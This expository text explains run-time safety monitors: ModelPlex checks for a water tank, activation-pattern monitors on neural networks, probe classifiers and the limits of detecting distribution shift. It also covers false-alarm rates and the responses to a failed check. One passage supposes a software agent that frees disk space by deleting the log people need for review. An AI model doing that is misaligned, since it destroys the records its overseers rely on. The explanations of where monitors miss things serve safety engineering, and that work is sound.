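- The model monitor compares successive measurements. At an inflow of 0.1 litres per second, the tank should go from 0.6 to 0.8 litres in 2 seconds. A reading of 0.9 fails the check, even though nothing has overflowed, because the model cannot explain it.
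- The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves. It would replace an inflow of 0.3 litres per second with an action that the proof covers.
- The prediction monitor allows the physics to differ from the model by a limited amount. If up to 0.05 litres per second might enter unexpectedly, it permits an inflow of at most 0.15.

For the tank, the model monitor comes down to a few arithmetic conditions. Write x⁺ for the new amount of water, f⁺ for the inflow, and t⁺ for the time since the last decision. The monitor checks that

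−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a state that meets the proof's assumptions, and every pair of successive measurements passes the monitor's check, then the latest measured state is safe. Each successful check shows that the model could have made the same transition. The model could therefore have reached the current state through the whole sequence of transitions, and the safety proof covers every state the model can reach. The guarantee doesn't require knowing the system's true equations, but it covers only the run the monitor has observed.

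When a check fails, a fallback controller takes over. For the tank, it might open the drain. The system is still safe when the fallback takes over if the prediction monitor approved the previous decision and the real physics stayed within the assumed limit. Mitsch and Platzer stress that some limit is necessary, because no monitor can guarantee safety if the system may deviate arbitrarily far from the model between measurements.

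The method was tested in a simulation with a decision every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller chose an inflow that was too high, and the controller monitor rejected it before it took effect. Between 12 and 14 seconds, an extra 0.05 litres per second entered the tank. The controller monitor did not react, because the command itself was acceptable. The model monitor detected the discrepancy at 14 seconds, and the disturbance was small enough for the fallback to keep the tank safe.

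A monitor can detect a cause that has no equation in the model, such as the extra inflow, by its effect on something the monitor measures. In the store room, suppose zone 4 rises from 20 to 22 °C although nobody has turned up its heater. The room is still well mixed, so the check on the spread passes. A model monitor's check would fail, because the rise does not fit the equation z4 = w + h4. The monitor could detect the stove before the room left the validated domain.

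A run-time check could still miss the infrared lamps if they warmed the air just as the heaters did. Mitsch and Platzer prove that their guarantee still holds when variables irrelevant to the model and its safety condition change freely, such as the water temperature in a tank whose only danger is overflow. The engineers' model similarly leaves out the temperature of the crates, but that omission matters. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) accordingly states that a safety proof applies to a real system only to the extent that the model is adequate.

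Generating the monitors was practical for the systems that Mitsch and Platzer tried. Their newer software automatically produced controller monitors for the tank, a car's cruise control, a speed limiter and a mobile robot in 0.3 to 23.4 seconds. The resulting formulas contained between 12 and 163 operators, so a computer can evaluate them quickly. Prediction monitors were harder to generate, and Mitsch and Platzer produced one only for the tank, using older software and some manual steps. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) later extended the chain of proofs to the controller's executable code and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. The proofs do not establish that the physical surroundings behave as modelled, so the monitors check this during operation.

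### Noisy and missing measurements

Real sensor readings would almost never satisfy x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ exactly, so an exact monitor would keep triggering the fallback. Mitsch and Platzer therefore include sensor error, clock drift and flow disturbance in the model. This makes the monitor more useful, but it can then miss small unmodelled influences. If the tolerance for zone 4 is half a degree per check, a draught that warms it by 0.4 degrees between checks will pass every time. The thermometer will eventually show that zone 4 is too warm, but a similar drift in an unmeasured quantity would not show on any instrument.

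*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to quantities that can't be measured directly. Its monitors infer a hidden variable from the way other variables change. Wheel slip, for example, is a difference between the command sent to a motor and its physical effect. The same idea could help with RowHammer, where a program can't read the charge in a memory cell but the memory controller could count how often the neighbouring row opens. Because the count doesn't determine the charge exactly, the controller would have to refresh the cell's row well before the count reached the lowest number known to cause an error.

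The 2018 paper also explains that if the controller monitor rejects a command, the fallback can replace it and the proof still applies, because the command has had no physical effect. If the model monitor detects a deviation, however, the unexpected physical change has already happened. The theorem for this case guarantees safety if the fallback starts from the state just before the deviation, but the system can't return to that state. A self-driving car that must stay at least a foot from other cars therefore needs a monitor on its stopping distance, because a collision may be unavoidable once the gap has shrunk to a foot.

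### Monitors on a network's activations

The designers of a neural network rarely have a proof about how it should behave, so they have to build monitors from examples. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) run the training images through the trained network again and keep those it classifies correctly. For each of these images, they record which units in a layer near the output are active, using 1 for a unit above zero and 0 otherwise. They store a separate set of these patterns for each class.

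During operation, the monitor compares the current pattern with those stored for the class the network has chosen. It raises an alarm if the pattern differs from every stored one in more than a set number of bits, γ. One network in the study had 40 monitored units. With γ = 2, the monitor would accept, for each stored pattern, the 40 patterns that differ from it in one bit and the 780 that differ in two, as well as the stored pattern itself.

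This network recognised handwritten digits with an error rate of 1.19% on images outside its training set. The last column of the table follows from that rate and the other figures.

| Bits allowed to differ | Images that raised an alarm | Alarms that were errors | Errors that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

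With a larger tolerance, an alarm is more likely to indicate an error, but the monitor misses more errors. With γ = 2, the monitor raises no alarm for 99.4% of images, including 84% of those the network misclassifies. For traffic signs, the monitor covered only the stop sign. Its strictest setting raised an alarm on about a third of the images, and the network had misclassified only one in ten of those. Allowing three bits to differ reduced the alarms to 4.58% of images, of which just over half were misclassified.

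Cheng and colleagues point out that whenever their monitor reports an unseen pattern, that pattern is absent from the stored set. This guarantees that the pattern is unfamiliar, but not that an error has occurred. They also chose the tolerance using images from the same distribution as the test images, so these error rates may not hold if conditions change.

On-off patterns also discard magnitudes. Suppose we write 1 for each store-room zone above 20 °C and 0 for the others. The well-mixed state (19, 20, 20, 21) gives the pattern 0001, and so does (10, 10, 10, 50). A monitor that had stored the pattern from the first state would accept the second.

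A monitor can instead record the range of each unit's values and raise an alarm when any value leaves its range. Together the ranges form a box. The validated zone temperatures all lie between 13 and 27 °C, so a reading of 50 in zone 4 falls outside the box. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*, a survey, covers both approaches, and *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) combines them by using several bits to record which interval each value falls in. It also adds the patterns that could arise if the state at an earlier layer differed from a training state by at most a chosen amount Δ, so that a small disturbance does not trigger an alarm.

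*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that using more bits per unit makes it harder to measure how different two patterns are. If 00, 01, 10 and 11 label four intervals from low to high, moving up one interval from 01 to 10 changes two bits, but moving up two from 00 to 10 changes only one.

To monitor a large layer, Cheng and colleagues keep only the units that most influence the output, measured by how much a small change in each unit would change the output. For the last layer before the output, this influence is the size of a weight, so measuring it on familiar inputs cannot mislead. Familiar inputs can mislead in earlier layers, where a unit on a dormant path may have almost no influence on the output for any of them. In the store room, a small change in z4 has no effect on the stock at 20 °C, so an engineer who used this test would leave zone 4 without a thermometer.

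### Monitoring a variable that decides whether the model applies

If researchers know which internal variable determines whether a high-level model is right, they can monitor that variable instead of how familiar the new state is in general. Li and colleagues' experiment with the logical expression "(o1 and o2) or o3" suggests a way to do this. The simpler model "the answer is o3" is right whenever "o1 and o2" is false, so a monitor only needs to check whether "o1 and o2" is false.

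Li and colleagues trained two classifiers to recognise such inputs, one on the truth values of o1, o2 and o3 and the other on features from the network's internal state. The two classifiers largely agreed, and both followed the value of "o1 and o2". The second kind of classifier could run alongside the network and withdraw the simpler model when it no longer applied, even if the input looked ordinary.

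This is a better target than unfamiliarity, but the classifier can misread it. The classifier was trained on expressions of one form, and the same internal features may not track "o1 and o2" in a different kind of text. The check also covers only the current input. Suppose o1 and o3 are false and o2 is true. The check passes because "o1 and o2" is false, but changing o1 to true changes the answer. Claiming that o1 has no influence therefore requires checking the state after the change as well.

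### Unfamiliar states and harmful states

A monitor can detect that a state is unfamiliar without determining whether it could affect the protected variable. For example, in the digit experiment at the strictest setting, the classifier was right on about 89% of the images with an unseen pattern, and 31% of its errors were on images whose patterns the monitor had stored.

A state between familiar ones may also behave differently from them. In the four-input network that Grant and colleagues constructed, the average of the two natural A states, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), belongs to class B. Suppose class A keeps a heater off and class B turns it on, so the state of the heater is the protected variable. On the straight line between the two A states, a state has the form (a, 1 − a, 1, 0), and its score, which must be above 0 for class A, is

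max(0, 0.5a − 0.25) + max(0, 0.5 − a).

Both terms are 0 at a = 0.5, and at every other point one of them is positive. So the midpoint (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) is the only state on the line that turns the heater on, although it lies between two states that keep it off.

A box around the two A states contains this midpoint. In the box, the first two inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, and the other two are fixed at 1 and 0. The score is 0 wherever the second input, b, is at most 0.5 and the first is at most (2 − b)/3. That region covers 7/24 of the box, or about 29%, and includes (0, 0, 1, 0), one of the natural B states. A monitor that accepted every state in the box as class A would therefore accept a state the designers already knew was in class B.

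One of the two safeguards Grant and colleagues suggest against hidden pathways is to audit which units are active. In this network, the natural states give the patterns 100 and 010 for class A and 000 for class B. The patched state (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which reaches class A through the normally inactive third unit, gives 001. A pattern monitor for class A would reject it unless the tolerance were at least two bits. But the midpoint gives 000, the usual pattern for class B, and the network assigns it to class B. If the input really belonged to class A, this monitor would not detect the error.

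The other safeguard is to move a patched state to the nearest mixture of natural states. For (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), that is the midpoint. Grant and colleagues observe that the third unit then switches off and the state no longer crosses into class A. They take this to confirm that the original effect came from the unfamiliar state. This is a reasonable test of how the intervention worked, but if we accepted every mixture of natural A states, we would again accept a state that turns the heater on.

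A separate box around each cluster of familiar states would exclude the midpoint, and here we can calculate from the equations how large the boxes can be. If every input is within e of its value in (1, 0, 1, 0), the first unit is at least 0.25 − 1.5e, which is positive when e is below 1/6. Around (0, 1, 1, 0), the second unit is at least 0.5 − e. So with a margin smaller than 1/6, both boxes contain only class A states, and we no longer have to infer that a state is safe from its resemblance to familiar ones. Such calculations are harder for large networks. Cheng and colleagues noted in 2018 that the proof tools of the time could handle only networks with few neurons, whereas their own monitors work on networks of any size.

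### What a learned monitor cannot promise

Some limits apply however cleverly someone designs a monitor. Let P be the distribution of states under the old conditions and Q the distribution under new ones. Any monitor raises an alarm on some set of states B. It raises false alarms with probability P(B) under the old conditions and detects the new conditions with probability Q(B). These two probabilities can differ by at most the total variation distance, so

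Q(B) ≤ P(B) + TV(P, Q).

That distance was 0.049 for the heater fault that raised the probability of a dangerously hot zone from 0.001 to 0.05. A monitor that uses only one day's temperatures and has a 1% false alarm rate can detect the fault on at most 5.9% of days, because on most days the zones look as they would without the fault.

That isn't much of a problem for the manager, who can always tell a hot day from the thermometer in zone 4. The fault is hard to detect on cool days, but it doesn't harm the stock then. This is a reason to doubt whether detecting a change of distribution is the right task. Such detection helps in deciding when to call a repair service, but protecting the stock requires a monitor that responds to heat.

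A monitor that learns only from familiar examples may also accept a state that never occurred during validation. If new conditions then produce that state every day, the monitor will never raise an alarm. It could avoid this only by rejecting every unrecorded state, including (20, 20, 19, 21) if nobody had recorded those temperatures. A useful learned monitor therefore depends on an assumption about which unrecorded states behave like recorded ones. The equation for the stock can justify that assumption in the store room, but the designers of a large network may have nothing comparable.

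### Rare harm and false alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful states are rare. Suppose one state in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 99% of harmful states and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million states:

- 100 are harmful, of which the monitor detects 99.
- 999,900 are harmless, of which 9,999 raise an alarm.

The share of real alarms is 99/(99 + 9,999), or about 1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

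With γ = 2, the digit monitor detected 16% of errors and raised an alarm on about 0.41% of correctly classified images. If it had the same detection and false-alarm rates for a harm that occurred once in 10,000 inputs, only about 0.4% of its alarms would be real. The share was much higher for the digits because errors were much more common.

Whether this false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on how often the monitor runs and how much disruption each false alarm causes. A daily check of the store room would give a false alarm about every 100 days, which a manager could tolerate. A machine that made one check a second would give about 864 false alarms a day, and its operators would probably start to ignore them.

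If the stock is worth 10,000 euros and an inspection always saves it when the alarm is real, responding to every alarm pays as long as an inspection costs less than about 98 euros. A second check with the same accuracy would raise the share of real alarms to about 50% if its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's. Reading the same thermometer twice would not achieve this, because a faulty thermometer would give the same wrong reading both times.

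### Checking a predicted state

A check on the current state may come too late to prevent harm from the next action. An alternative is to predict the action's result and check that before acting. The prediction must include the variables the monitor needs. If the manager's software predicts only that lighting the stove will bring T to 20, the prediction passes any check on T, but the monitor can't use it to check the spread.

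A software agent asked to free disk space poses the same problem. Deleting old downloads and deleting the log that people need for review would both fit the predicted outcome "20 gigabytes free." To protect the log, the monitor needs a list of the files that each command would remove.

A predictor that outputs low-level values can also be wrong in the states where people need it. Suppose a program learned to predict zone temperatures from days on which all four heaters had equal settings. On those days, the rule "each zone's temperature equals the outside temperature plus the average heat" worked very well. When it is 10 °C outside and a stove adds 40 degrees to zone 4, the average heat is 10 degrees per zone, so the program predicts (20, 20, 20, 20). The monitor accepts this predicted state, but the actual temperatures are (10, 10, 10, 50).

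A safety margin based on past errors would not prevent this. If the program's predictions had always been within 1 degree, the engineers might check every state within 1 or even 5 degrees of the prediction, but the error for zone 4 is 30 degrees. The prediction monitor in ModelPlex also depends on an assumed limit. ModelPlex states the limit openly, but someone still has to justify it for the unfamiliar state.

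Checking the action as well as the predicted state helps because the validated domain consists of contexts and interventions together. Nobody validated the program for use on days when the stove is lit, so a monitor could reject its prediction for such a day without knowing what the stove would do. After an approved action, a model monitor can compare the prediction with the measured result and stop relying on the program if they disagree. This protects later decisions, but acting on the first wrong prediction may already have spoiled the stock.

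The time between checks matters too. On Mercury-Redstone 1, the rocket had no electrical connection to the ground for only 21 milliseconds. An instrument taking one instantaneous reading per second would have had about a 2% chance of catching that interval. Even frequent readings would have helped only if something could have responded before the relay closed. Checking the planned order and timing of the disconnections before launch would have been more useful.

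### Responses to a failed check

If the check fails, the argument for safety may no longer apply. Someone still has to decide what to do, and each possible response has its own requirements and drawbacks.

| Response | What it requires | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | a safe way to stop | lost service, or harm from stopping |
| Switch to a fallback | a fallback validated for the current state | worse performance, and little time to act |
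| Use the low-level model | complete equations and measurements | more computation and more sensors |
| Treat the path as open | a way to protect the variable without the no-path claim | inspections, delays and refused actions |

Stopping works well for a software agent about to run a doubtful command, because discarding the command leaves the files as they were. It works less well for an aeroplane, or for a store room in winter. If it is 10 °C outside and somebody turns off every heater, the room settles at (10, 10, 10, 10). That state is well mixed, but its mean of 10 °C is below the range the engineers validated. A fallback can cause the same problem, so the engineers have to test it from the states in which it might take over as well as from ordinary ones.

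The low-level model is the natural choice when the path is dormant and the equations include it. At (50, 10, 10, 10), the monitor on the spread raises an alarm, but the equation for the stock shows that nothing will spoil, so the manager can continue without an inspection. An unexplained rise in temperature would cast doubt on the equations themselves, so the manager would not be justified in relying on them to skip the inspection.

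Treating the path as open requires the least knowledge, because it works even when nobody knows why the check failed. The manager assumes that the new state might spoil the stock, and moves the crates to another building or sends someone to look at them. But a false alarm takes as much work as a real one. If moving the crates takes a day and false alarms are frequent, the manager will be tempted to raise the spread limit from 2 degrees to 10. At a mean of 25 °C, that would let zone 4 reach 35 °C without an alarm.
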